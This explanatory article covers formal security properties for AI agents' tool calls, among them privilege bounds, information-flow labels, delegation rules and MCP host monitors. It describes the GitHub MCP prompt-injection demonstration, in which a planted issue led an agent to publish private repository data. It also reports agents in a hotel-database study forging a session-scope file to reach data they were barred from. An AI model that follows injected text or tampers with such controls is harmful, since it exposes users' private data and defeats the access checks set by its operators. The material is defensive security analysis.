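# Formal security properties for AI agents' tool calls: limits on privilege, data flow and resource use

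## Tool calls and what it means to state a security property of them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. The model receives a request, proposes an action such as opening a file or sending an email, receives the result, and repeats this until the task is done. Each proposal is a tool call, a request to run one named function with given arguments. A formal security property of tool calls is a condition on these requests that is precise enough for a program to check or a proof to establish. Common conditions concern privilege (a call uses no more authority than it should), data flow (private data reaches only servers that are allowed to hold it) and resource use (the agent stays under a limit on calls, money or time).

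Security researchers developed most of the vocabulary for stating security properties in the 1970s and 1980s, for large shared computers whose operators had to run programs they had no reason to trust. Anyone who deploys an agent is in much the same position.

### From proposal to action

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which a developer specifies the available operations and the format of their inputs and outputs. The model emits a structured request, ordinary code rather than the model carries out the operation, and the result is added to the conversation. Adding the result to the conversation matters for security because everything the model has to work from is in one body of text, its context, where an email fetched by a tool appears alongside the user's own request.

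The ordinary code belongs to a host application, such as a desktop assistant or a programming editor. Many hosts connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Its software kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). MCP's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or over the internet. The host creates one client for each server, and that client communicates only with that server. When the model requests a tool call to post a comment on a bug report, the host passes the request to the right client, which sends the server the function's name and arguments. The server posts the comment and returns a result through the client to the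 host.

The host keeps the full conversation. Servers are supposed to receive only what they need and to have no view of one another, so the host is the natural place to monitor a whole run. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, treats the host as the point that enforces policy because the model never connects to a data source directly.

The July 2026 version of the protocol is also stateless, so a server cannot rely on a session to connect one call with the next. A server that needs to remember a shopping cart returns an identifier, which the model passes as an argument in later calls. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) warns that the identifier only names the cart, so a server that authenticates its callers should check on every call that the caller may use that cart. The same document requires servers to limit the rate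 of tool calls. The host is better placed to cap the total number of calls in a run, because a run may involve several servers. The document recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

### Prompt injection

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, points out that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel and that the protocol does not enforce a boundary between them. Prompt injection exploits the missing boundary: an attacker plants text in something the agent will read, and the model follows it as if the user had written it.

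In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs gave a demonstration that later work often discusses. The demonstration, described in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), used GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in repositories. Anyone can file an issue, meaning a bug report or request, on a public repository. The user in the demonstration had one public repository, a small Pac-Man game, and several private ones. The researchers filed an issue on the game, complaining that its author was not widely recognised and asking the reader to fix this by going through the README files of all the author's repositories and adding a chapter. Willison reproduces the issue's text in a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

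The user then asked the agent, Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, pulled data from the private repositories, and published it in a pull request, a proposed change to the game's code that anyone could view. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

No tool in this chain was malicious, and the server's code had no bug. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Willison calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out.

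One demonstration on a 2025 model is no evidence of how often a current model would follow the same text. Training a model to resist such text may lower that rate, which would be worthwhile, but a lower rate does not guarantee that every attack fails. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) observes that benchmarks of known attacks cannot show that no attack succeeds, and cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to their targets got past twelve recent defences. An attacker who can file issues for free can also keep trying.

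Dongol therefore assumes that the attacker chooses which pieces of text the model treats as instructions and when the model follows them. A proof of security has to hold even then. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* states a similar assumption as a rule of thumb: anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do because of a model's mistake or an attacker's injection.

A security property need not forbid the model from ever obeying a stranger, as an example from Dongol shows. Suppose a calendar assistant sends its owner's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. A stranger who writes "send your calendar" instead of a proper request has injected an instruction, and the assistant obeys it, but the stranger learns only what a proper request would have revealed. If the same stranger obtains a password-reset code, security has failed. The two cases differ in what leaves the system,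 which software outside the model can observe.

### The monitor and the deputy

The idea of putting the check outside the untrusted program comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel that advised the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them might write hostile programs. Teams hired to break into such systems had always succeeded. Anderson adds that a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown, which is similar to Dongol's complaint about benchmarks.

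Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access by every program against a list of what that program's user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

Anderson checked a Honeywell machine of the time against these requirements. The hardware confined each program to its own memory, but programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Treating the operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse. An agent's host can also let actions bypass its monitor. If one of its tools runs shell commands, a single approved call can start a script that makes a hundred network requests, and a monitor that checks only tool calls will not check those requests.

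Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* drew eight design principles from this kind of experience. Nearly all work on agents draws on two of them. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object for authority. Least privilege means every program and every user operates with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder add that complete mediation requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request.

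On a time-shared computer, that meant passwords and a careful supervisor program. It is much harder for an agent. In the GitHub attack, every call carried the user's own credentials, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong, even though a stranger had in effect written the request.

*The Confused Deputy* (1988), by the operating system designer Norm Hardy, describes a program in this position. It tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, so the billing information was lost.

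The code for writing debugging output had been correct until the operators added the licence. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a file and authorises its use. To direct output to the billing file, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

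An agent is a confused deputy whenever it acts on a stranger's text with its owner's authority. A tool server can also be one. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, applies the term to a server that uses its own credentials on behalf of many callers.

Least privilege partly helps with this. It would have limited the agent in the GitHub attack to the one repository the request concerned, rather than all of its user's repositories. But some jobs require both reading private code and posting public comments. Even the smallest set of privileges for such a job is enough for a leak, so the rule has to account for how calls combine.

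### Traces and properties

A trace is the ordered record of one run: the inputs the agent read, the calls it made and the results that came back. Write u for the user's request, cᵢ for the i-th call and rᵢ for its result. The trace is then

τ = (u, c₁, r₁, c₂, r₂, …, cₙ, rₙ).

Researchers differ on how much a trace should include. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defence that blocks calls unlike those in known legitimate runs, models the trace as only the request and the calls, but separately records each argument's provenance, meaning where it came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which checks recorded attacks against formal rules, finds that the value of such checking depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. For example, even a perfectly stated rule about strangers can't be checked on a trace that leaves out who wrote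 the issue.

A property is a condition that each trace meets or fails regardless of any other trace. To prevent the GitHub attack, Invariant Labs propose the property that no two calls in a session may name different repositories. A program can check this from function names and arguments, and enforcing it would have stopped the agent when it first tried to open a private repository. The rule would also stop an agent from comparing a public bug report with the private code that causes the bug, so Invariant Labs' claim that it keeps full functionality within authorised boundaries seems too generous.

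Some security requirements do not take this form. Noninterference, the strictest rule about secrets, requires that two runs which differ only in their secrets look identical to an outsider, so one trace is not enough to check it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterises which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring execution.

For a property of single traces, *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) defines the monitor as a deterministic function of the proposed event, the trace so far and the policy. The event is added to the trace if the monitor allows it; otherwise the trace stays the same. The accompanying proof assumes that every effect passes through the monitor and that the system translates real actions into events correctly, but it assumes nothing about how the language model behaves. The guarantee therefore depends on the software around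 the model, and Anderson's three requirements apply to that software.

### Alex's repository

A simplified version of the GitHub attack, which Microsoft also uses, is enough to compare the three requirements. An assistant works for Alex, who can read a private code repository. The assistant can read that repository too, along with issues that strangers post on a public repository, and it can comment on those issues. It may make 20 calls in a run. Alex asks it to deal with the open issues, and one of them, from a stranger, asks for private code. If the model complies, the trace contains three calls:

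1. `read_issue(7)` returns the stranger's text.
2. `read_file("core/login.py")` returns private code.
3. `post_comment(7, …)` publishes the code under the issue.

Alex is allowed to do each of these things, so a monitor that checks one call at a time against Alex's permissions, as in Anderson's original scheme, approves all three.

The privilege requirement is that a call may do only what every principal that influenced it is allowed to do. A principal is any person, organisation or agent that can author information and hold permissions. The data-flow requirement is that information may go only to those entitled to read everything it was derived from. The resource requirement is that the run stops at 20 calls.

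Some notation makes these exact. Let eff(c) be the effective privilege of a call c, meaning the set of actions it can actually carry out, regardless of the permissions formally granted. Let infl(c) be the principals who influenced the call, and perm(p) the actions open to principal p. Let data(c) be the pieces of data used in the call's arguments, readers(d) those allowed to read a piece d, and audience(c) everyone who can see what the call sends, including servers.

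| Requirement | Constraint on every call cᵢ in the trace | What the monitor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | eff(cᵢ) ⊆ perm(p) for every p in infl(cᵢ) | whose text influenced the call |
| Data flow | audience(cᵢ) ⊆ readers(d) for every d in data(cᵢ) | where the data came from and who can see the destination |
| Resources | i ≤ 20 | how many calls have already run |

The privilege constraint stops the attack at the second call, because the stranger influenced that call and may not read the private file. It would allow the third call, since anyone may comment on a public issue. The data-flow constraint allows the file to enter the assistant's context but blocks the third call, because the comment would be public.

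Neither the privilege constraint nor the data-flow constraint makes the other redundant. If Alex asks for a progress note on the public repository and the model pastes in private code by mistake, the privilege constraint is satisfied because no stranger has influenced the call, but the comment still breaks the data-flow constraint. If an issue contains an instruction to reread every public issue repeatedly, an assistant that follows it breaks neither constraint, and only the limit on the number of calls ends the run.

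Counting is simple as long as every call passes through one counter. Influence is harder to determine, because once the stranger's issue is in the context, it may have shaped any later call, and the call itself doesn't show whether it did. A cautious monitor will therefore add the stranger to infl(c) for every later call c. If the issue is an honest bug report and Alex wants the assistant to find the fault in the private code, the monitor will block that too.

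## Theory of privilege limits: whose permissions bound a call

A privilege limit is an inequality requiring that what a call can do stay within some set of permissions. For Alex's assistant, that set came from everyone who had influenced the call. Other researchers have used the permissions granted to the agent itself, the permissions of the code that made the call, or the database rows a user may read. The choice matters because an attack can stay within some of these limits at every step, even though they are meant to prevent it.

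### The agent's grant and the tools' declarations

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, propose a framework called MCPShield. It combines a catalogue of 23 attacks with a model of an MCP system as a machine that changes state with each protocol operation, and it defines four properties that every run of the machine should have. Two of them concern data and one concerns changes to tools after approval. The fourth, "privilege boundedness", requires that in every state σ an agent a satisfies

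eff(σ, a) ⊆ cap(a) ∩ ⋃ perm(t), with the union over all t in active(σ, a).

Here eff(σ, a) is what agent a can effectively do in state σ, cap(a) is the set of capabilities it holds, perm(t) is the set of permissions that tool t declares, and active(σ, a) is the set of tools in use.

Under the inequality, an agent cannot use a capability it does not hold or write to disk through a tool that declared only reading. Acharya and Gupta also list the inequality as a defence against capability chaining, in which an attacker combines harmless calls into a harmful result. Their example is a tool that reads files combined with a tool that sends email.

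Suppose the agent holds both capabilities, so cap(a) = {read, send}, and each tool declares the one permission it needs. With both tools active, the union and the right-hand side are both {read, send}. If the agent reads a payroll file and mails it to a stranger, it uses exactly {read, send}, so the theft never violates the inequality.

If only the tool now running counted as "active", both calls would still be allowed, because the bound would be {read} during the first and {send} during the second. Taking the intersection of the tools' permissions instead of the union would give the empty set, so the agent could do nothing while both tools were active. The harm comes from the email containing what the first tool returned, and none of these sets records that.

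A separate part of MCPShield, its composition policy, would stop the chain. The policy is a table that specifies, for each ordered pair of tools, whether the second may run after the first in the same trace. Forbidding `send_email` after `read_file` prevents the theft, but it also prevents the agent from reading a meeting agenda and mailing it to the participants.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) extends the same idea and proves that no admitted sequence of actions contains a prohibited combination. The proof requires a complete list of prohibitions and a system that admits actions one at a time. Completeness is the harder condition to meet, since somebody has to foresee every dangerous combination. The prohibitions apply to types of action, so if every email has the same type, a message to a colleague is treated the same as a message to a stranger.

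The left-hand side of the inequality is no easier to get right. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file, and determined which ones three coding agents could bring about in each of their modes. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the built-in file editor but keeps the shell, which can also change files, so it could reach the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell and could reach only 76.

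A monitor that computes effective privilege from a list of enabled tools will therefore underestimate it whenever the list includes a shell. An accurate declaration for a shell would have to cover nearly everything the operating system allows, so MCPShield's inequality would exclude very little.

### Callers, and code that has already returned

Programming language designers faced the question of whose permissions count well before AI agents existed. Java and Microsoft's .NET let code from different sources run in one process, such as a trusted library alongside a small program from an unknown website. Both used stack inspection to control what that code could do. When code attempts a protected operation, the system checks the call stack, the list of functions that have started but not yet returned, and allows the operation only if every function on the list has the permission.

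Fournet and Gordon (2002), in *Stack Inspection*, describe the code on the stack as a compound principal whose rights are the intersection of the rights of its members. A web program that may draw on the screen but may not open files cannot open one by calling a trusted library, because the program is still on the stack when the check happens. This handles Hardy's confused deputy problem when the attacker is the caller.

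Stack inspection fails when the attacker's code has already finished. In one of Fournet and Gordon's examples, a trusted function calls an untrusted function to get a file name, then displays that file. The untrusted function returns "secrets". It is no longer on the stack when the check runs, so the check passes.

An agent is in this position at almost every step. The tool that fetched the stranger's issue has returned before the model proposes its next call, so a check of the current callers would find only the assistant, acting for Alex.

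Abadi and Fournet, in *Access Control based on Execution History* (2003), therefore proposed using everything that has run. Each piece of code has fixed static rights, and whenever it executes, the system updates the current rights:

current rights := current rights ∩ static rights of this code.

The loss of rights persists after the code returns. Later code can explicitly restore rights, but only up to its own static rights. Under this rule, running the untrusted function that chose "secrets" would have removed the right to open the file.

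History-based control removes rights after untrusted code runs, even if that code did nothing of consequence. *Beyond Stack Inspection* (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, 2007) gives an example program that first calls an untrusted method, which only prints "The program has started", and then opens a password file. History-based control blocks the file access, but the program works if the programmer swaps the two lines.

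Their own proposal, information-based access control, attaches permissions to values and checks "all and only" the code responsible for an operation. This is feasible in an ordinary program, where the system can follow a value from one variable to the next. An agent's monitor has to count everything in the context as an influence, so the rule becomes as coarse as history-based control.

### Every principal who influenced the call

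Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, apply the intersection to the people and agents whose information the model has read. They call an action a at time t a privilege escalation if at least one principal who influenced it may not perform it:

there is a principal u in I(a) such that P_t(u, a) is false.

I(a) is the set of principals who influenced the action. P_t is the organisation's existing access-control relation when the action runs, so the agent needs no separate policy. The definition does not depend on whether anyone meant harm. If a stranger induces the agent to do something the stranger was already permitted to do, there is no privilege escalation.

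Nobody can observe I(a) directly, so the defence, also called Conflux, relies on the authors recorded for each document, message or database entry. The monitor collects the authors recorded for everything the agent has read and for any argument that carries authority, such as the target of a change. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this set the decision context, DC(a). The core rule permits the action only if the decision context is known, is not empty, and contains only principals who may perform a.

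In one of their examples, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the repair status from a report by Ben. A defence that rejected every argument taken from a document would block this useful task. Conflux's rule allows the update if both Ava and Ben have permission to update the record. If Ben doesn't, the rule blocks the update, even if his report is accurate and Ava wants the record to match it.

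If X and Y are sets of principals and X ⊆ Y, every action permitted for Y is also permitted for X, so reading something new can remove permissions but never add them. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also show that no sound rule could permit more using only the recorded context and the access-control relation. Soundly permitting more actions therefore requires better records of influence or a change to the permissions.

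Their confinement theorem establishes that no action the monitor admits is a privilege escalation, under five assumptions:

1. Every action with an outside effect passes through the monitor, which runs it only if the core rule and several separate checks all permit it.
2. The records include every input that influenced the action and identify who supplied it. This covers inputs that only affected which tool the model chose or which step came next.
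3. The software computes the intersection rule correctly.
4. The action that runs is the one the monitor checked, and the monitor checks permissions again at the moment of execution.
5. The decision context contains at least one principal and no unknown author.

The proof is by induction over the steps of a run. A read adds authors to the context and never removes any. When the agent proposes an action, the second assumption guarantees that everyone who actually influenced the action is in the decision context. The rule has checked each member of that context, and the fourth assumption ensures that the result of the check still holds when the action runs. Most of the difficulty is in the second assumption, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider the most contestable.

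Two of their cases show how it can fail. In the first, Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records Ava as the only author, so the rule no longer checks the attacker's permissions. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a derived document to keep every author of its sources. A system can ensure this for copies it makes itself, but not easily for text that a person retypes.

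In the second case, an attacker controls a gateway that forwards a trusted person's message and withholds another message that contradicts it. The attacker changes what the agent does, even though the context contains no false text and everything in it has a trusted author.

The fourth assumption matters because permissions change while an agent works. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) considers an agent that prepares a software deployment and loses its only approval before the deployment runs. The software and its destination have not changed, so a check for changed files still passes. In the paper's experiment, a service that checked only the resource accepted all twelve production changes that agents submitted after losing approval.

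Conflux's rule is related to the low-water-mark rule that Biba described in 1977 for protecting data integrity. Under Biba's rule, a program that reads less trustworthy information drops to that information's integrity level. LOMAC later applied the rule to ordinary operating systems and ran into the same conflict between security and usefulness. Conflux is more selective because it tracks whose information the agent has read. After reading a stranger's issue, Alex's assistant may still comment in public, since both Alex and the stranger may do so, but it may no longer change the private repository.

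How much an agent can do then depends on the order in which it reads documents. Suppose one action needs Ava's document and only Ava may perform it, while another needs Ben's document and only Ben may perform it. An agent that reads both documents first can perform neither action, but it can perform both if it reads Ava's document, performs Ava's action, and then opens Ben's document in a separate context to perform Ben's action. If a single action needs both documents and either Ava or Ben may not perform it, the agent cannot perform it in any order.

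### Private code first, the issue second

The privilege constraint stopped the attack on Alex's repository because the assistant read the stranger's issue before it tried to read private code. Now suppose Alex asks the assistant to review the login code and then deal with the open issues. Alex wrote the code, and the stranger's issue again contains a request for a copy of it.

| Call | Principals in the context when the call runs | Principals without permission |
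|---|---|---|
| `read_file("core/login.py")` | Alex | none |
| `read_issue(7)` | Alex | none |
| `post_comment(7, …)` | Alex and the stranger | none |

The third call publishes the private code, and the intersection rule permits it. Anyone may comment on a public issue, so everybody in the context has that permission.

This is consistent with the confinement theorem, because its permissions cover kinds of action, not particular recipients or contents. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt state that the theorem "is not an exfiltration result", so it does not cover disclosure. The complete design sends reads and messages to separate checks on who may read the data, who can see the result and whether there is consent. A correct visibility check would block the comment. Conflux would also leave the read in the original attack to such a check, because its core rule applies only to actions with outside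 effects.

The advice to act before reading untrusted text is sensible when the sensitive action is a write, because the write is finished before the stranger can influence it. But the advice can make a leak easier when the sensitive action is a read, because the private code is already in the context when the stranger's instructions arrive. Handling the issue in a fresh context avoids this, provided the code is not carried over.

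### Limits that travel with the data

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the limit to each piece of data. A value v carries a set B(v) of sinks it may still reach. A sink is an operation that has an effect, together with its scope, such as sending data to web addresses with a given prefix. The paper calls this set a budget, although it does not count anything.

Data from an origin o starts with the set Init(o), which the operator chooses. When tool t combines values x₁ to xₖ into a new value y, the system computes

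B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where Pass(t) is an upper limit that the tool's manifest, a description of its inputs and effects, sets on its results. A call with an outside effect may run only if the sink it needs is in B(x) for every value x that contributed to its arguments.

Suppose an agent summarises a salary spreadsheet together with public news. The salaries may appear on the user's screen but may not be sent in a web request, while the news may do both. The summary may therefore appear only on the screen. Jiang and colleagues prove by the same reasoning that if a call runs without a special exception, every original source of its arguments had permission at the start to reach the call's destination, whatever sequence of tools processed the data in between.

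In Alex's case, private code might start with two permitted sinks, Alex's screen and the private repository. Issue text might start with those two and public comments. Once both are in the context, the intersection contains only the screen and the private repository, so the system blocks the public comment. The order in which the agent reads them doesn't matter. The system would also block a comment that said only "Thanks, we are looking into it", because it cannot determine whether the model used the private code in writing it.

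ChainCaps can also permit a call that Conflux forbids. If the operator lets issue text reach the private repository so that the assistant can file bug reports there, a stranger's issue could induce the assistant to write harmful code there too. Conflux would block that write because the stranger isn't allowed to write to the repository. ChainCaps would block it only if the operator had defined a narrower sink for the bug reports.

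Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps as an intermediary between agents and MCP servers. They used five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, and 82 tasks chosen to provoke unsafe combinations. Attacks succeeded in 25 to 68 percent of attempts without the defence and in at most 4.8 percent with it, while the agents still completed at least 96 percent of the harmless tasks. Most of the remaining failures passed through shell commands or scripts, where the intermediary could not track the data.

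The quality of the manifests made a larger difference than the choice of model. In a separate comparison, manifests written by experts blocked every attack and let every harmless task finish, while naive ones blocked 27.3 percent of attacks and let half of the harmless tasks finish. The theorem guarantees that permissions do not grow after the start, so it does not protect against mistakes in the initial permissions or in a tool's description.

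### Limits on what a tool can return

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) studies a database that many hotels share. In the usual design, a tool such as `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)` checks that the user is allowed to see the requested hotel and then returns its bookings. This check is sound when an ordinary program supplies the hotel ID, but a language model may take the ID from an attacker's text, and the check will pass for any hotel the user is allowed to see. One successful injection against an agent working for the manager of 30 hotels can therefore reach the data of all 30.

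Their remedy is to remove the hotel from the tool's arguments. The server takes the permitted hotels from a signed credential, and a layer below the tool adds the restriction to every database query. The property they want is scope confinement. For a user p and any sequence of calls σ, including one chosen by an attacker,

Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(t), with the union over all hotels t that p may see.

The supporting argument depends on four assumptions: all data pass through the restricted path, the credential lists the right hotels, nobody alters the list during a connection, and no connection passes from one user to another. The restriction must also apply to every table in a query. In the system studied, one link between tables led to another hotel's records in 15.72 percent of rows, because a returning guest might have registered at another hotel. Restricting only the bookings table would have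 left those guests' names and contact details exposed.

The definition of scope confinement requires less than the remedy provides. The usual design also satisfies the definition, since a server that checks `hotel_id` correctly never returns a row the user isn't allowed to see. In their experiment, Baig and colleagues applied a stricter standard and counted any row from a hotel other than the one the user was working on as a violation.

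The researchers ran 373 trials on eight model configurations, and the two designs differed by that standard. In the trials where a request for another hotel's figures sounded like normal business, agents using the usual design requested them in 26 of 41 cases, and the server returned them every time. Three versions of GPT-5.6, which accounted for 15 of the 41 cases, never requested them. When the argument naming the hotel was removed, no tool call could request another hotel's figures. But in 12 of 56 such trials, the agent got the data by forging the file that held the session's scope, which breaks the assumption that nobody alters the list.

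So limiting the session to one hotel, a narrower permission than the user's own, provided the protection in the experiment. A credential for only the public repository would have the same effect for Alex, but a task that needs both repositories needs a credential for both. With that credential, the leak satisfies scope confinement, which limits the rows a tool returns but not where the agent sends them.

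### Why delegated authority may only shrink

Giving an agent a narrower permission than its user holds is a form of delegation. Agents also delegate to one another, as when one agent plans a task and assigns parts of it to helpers. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) states the usual rule for a parent p and a child c:

Cap(c) ⊆ Cap(p).

If each agent can give a helper only permissions it has itself, the last agent in a chain has no permissions that the first lacks. Without this rule, an agent that is not allowed to delete files could get around the restriction by creating a helper that is.

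An agent also has reason to delegate less authority than the rule allows. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, points out that a single step of a task rarely needs the authority of the whole task, and that the excess adds to the harm an injection or a model's mistake can do. The draft describes signed tokens that list permitted tools and restrict their arguments. An agent can derive a narrower token for a helper without contacting the original issuer, and the service that receives the call can verify the whole chain. The helper acts under the token it received, much as Hardy's compiler would have acted under the user's capability for a file.

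Delegation cannot give the receiver more authority than the giver has, but the receiver may end up with more than it had before. If Ben has no permissions and Ava authorises Ben for one action, Ben can now take that action, but still can't do anything that Ava could not. When a helper needs more authority than its parent has, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires a new grant from an independent authority. Conflux's theorem does not yet cover such changes in authority, because the system specifies delegation but does not enable it while agents run.

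*DelegateGuard* (2026) compares a child's grant with its parent's by purpose, kinds of data, operations, sinks and remaining depth of delegation. The first four may not be broader than the parent's, and the depth must be lower, so every chain of delegation ends. In its example, an agent may summarise confidential contracts and send the results to the user or to internal systems. It can create a helper that formats the summary and returns it to the user. If the agent tries to add an outside web address to the helper's sinks, the system rejects the grant before the helper's model has proposed anything.

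It can be hard for a program to check whether one grant is a subset of another. Permission to read customer case 123 is narrower than permission to read all support records, but a program can establish this only if it has data showing that the case is one of those records. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that such an ordering depends on the domain. Niyikiza's draft partly avoids the problem by using kinds of restriction that a program can compare by their structure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing at each step as an idea shared by a few early proposals, not yet a consensus. It also says there is no settled way to describe a task's scope precisely enough for software while keeping it comprehensible to users.

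The subset rule also allows a child agent to have all of its parent's permissions. Chen and colleagues found that the assistants created by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had the same authority as the assistant that created them. This complies with the rule, but each new assistant is another agent that an attacker might influence.

Even real narrowing at every step can leave a dangerous combination intact. If a parent may read private files and send messages, a child can lose a dozen other permissions and keep those two. Muruaga therefore includes prohibited combinations in the grant itself. A scope consists of resources R, action types A, data classes D and prohibited combinations X, and delegation combines the parent's scope with the scope of the child's role:

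S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Permissions can only disappear and prohibitions can only accumulate.

The system must check those prohibitions against the whole session, because a parent can split a prohibited combination between two children. Alex's assistant might give one helper access only to the private repository and let a second helper only post public comments. Both grants are narrower than Alex's, and neither helper could leak the code alone. But the first helper returns the code to the assistant, which passes it to the second as ordinary text, and the second posts it. Each grant passes a check against its parent's permissions, but the record of the whole session contains both the read and the public comment.

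## Theory of data-flow limits: keeping private data from untrusted servers

Alex's two helpers can leak the private code because it passes between them as ordinary text, with no record of who may read it. Information-flow control adds that record by attaching a label to each piece of data. It combines the labels when an agent mixes data, and checks the combined label against the destination before any data leaves.

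### Labels and the order between them

Denning worked out the theory in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), when operating systems checked who could open a file but not where its contents went afterwards. In today's notation, the model has a set of labels, a relation ⊑ ("can flow to") and an operation ⊔ ("join"). A ⊑ B means information labelled A may move to a place labelled B. A ⊔ B is the label of anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B.

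Denning derives the rules for the flow relation and the join from consistency. If a policy let data move from A to B and from B to C, but not from A to C, a program could make the forbidden move in two permitted steps, so the relation has to be transitive. If a program could write a + b to a file but not a alone, it could set b to zero and write a anyway, so a file that may receive the combination must also be allowed to receive each part. A file that may receive a and b separately may as well receive their combination, because a program could compute it from the two copies. The join is therefore the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both input labels. A set of labels with this kind of order and join is called a lattice.

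The central condition follows. A value computed from a₁ to aₙ may go to a destination b only if

ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) ⊑ ℓ(b),

where ℓ(x) is the label of x. Because the relation is transitive, checking each operation is enough to secure every sequence of operations. MCPShield's privilege inequality had no such property, so an agent could read a payroll file and mail it to a stranger without breaking it. With labels, the contents of the file keep the payroll label, and the email fails the check.

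The simplest lattice has two labels, public and confidential. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also uses sets of readers as labels. A label with fewer readers is stricter, so data with readers S may go to an audience R only if R ⊆ S. The join of two labels is the intersection of their reader sets. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. The reader-set lattice expresses the data-flow constraint from Alex's case.

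Integrity labels work in the opposite direction to confidentiality labels. Trusted data may flow anywhere, and a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Each piece of data carries both an integrity label and a confidentiality label. Costa and colleagues label the user's request trusted and public by default, so a password typed into it could go to any server unless someone chose a stricter label.

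### What a server may receive

When an agent calls a tool, the destination is a server. MCPShield groups servers into trust domains, each with a common policy and a clearance. Acharya and Gupta define data confinement as the requirement that, for every piece of data d that moves from a domain Dᵢ to a different domain Dⱼ,

ℓ(d) ⊑ ℓ(Dⱼ), or declassify(d, Dⱼ) is explicitly authorised.

Declassification is a deliberate loosening of a confidentiality label. To enforce the property, their architecture checks every argument of every call to a tool t:

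ℓ(arg) ⊑ ℓ(D_server(t)).

Suppose a hospital's agent reads a patient's record and then asks a public weather server for the forecast in the patient's city. The city came from the record, so the data-flow check fails unless someone has authorised the city's release.

However, MCPShield would allow the attack on Alex's repository, because one GitHub server holds both the private code and the public comments. MCPShield labels data by the domain of the server that produced them, and the malicious comment makes the agent send the code back to that same domain. Data confinement applies only between different domains, so it does not restrict the call. The check on arguments passes because it compares the domain's label with itself.

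Clearance therefore has to be assigned to a narrower destination, such as one repository or the recipients of one message. Costa and colleagues compare the people allowed to read the data with everyone who can read the channel. In Microsoft's prototype, the policy for a chat tool fetches the channel's current members and checks whether all of them may read the message.

The server's own clearance still matters, because whoever runs the server can see what arrives. Metere (2026) points out in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that MCP has no field for a server to declare what class of data it may handle. The certificate behind a secure web connection shows only that the host reached the address it requested, and an attacker can get a valid certificate for their own address.

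Metere's extension leaves MCP's messages unchanged. Each server publishes a small file at a fixed address, containing its identity, its clearance and a digital signature. Before the first tool call, the host

1. fetches the file and confirms that it describes an MCP server;
2. looks up the signing key in its own list of trusted keys and checks that the key has not expired;
3. checks that the list entitles this key to vouch for the clearance in the file;
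4. verifies the signature;
5. checks that the clearance is at least the required level and that the file covers the server's address.

The third step prevents a server's operator from raising the server's level. If the host trusts a key only up to the level "internal", a valid signature with that key cannot raise a server to "restricted".

The levels are ranked in a single order, so the comparison is rank(server) ≥ rank(required). A single order cannot express that two hospitals may each handle their own patient records but not each other's. Each server also has one clearance for all its tools, which recreates the problem with Alex's two repositories. Metere lists clearance for individual tools as future work, and leaves checking the content sent to an admitted server to a separate monitor.

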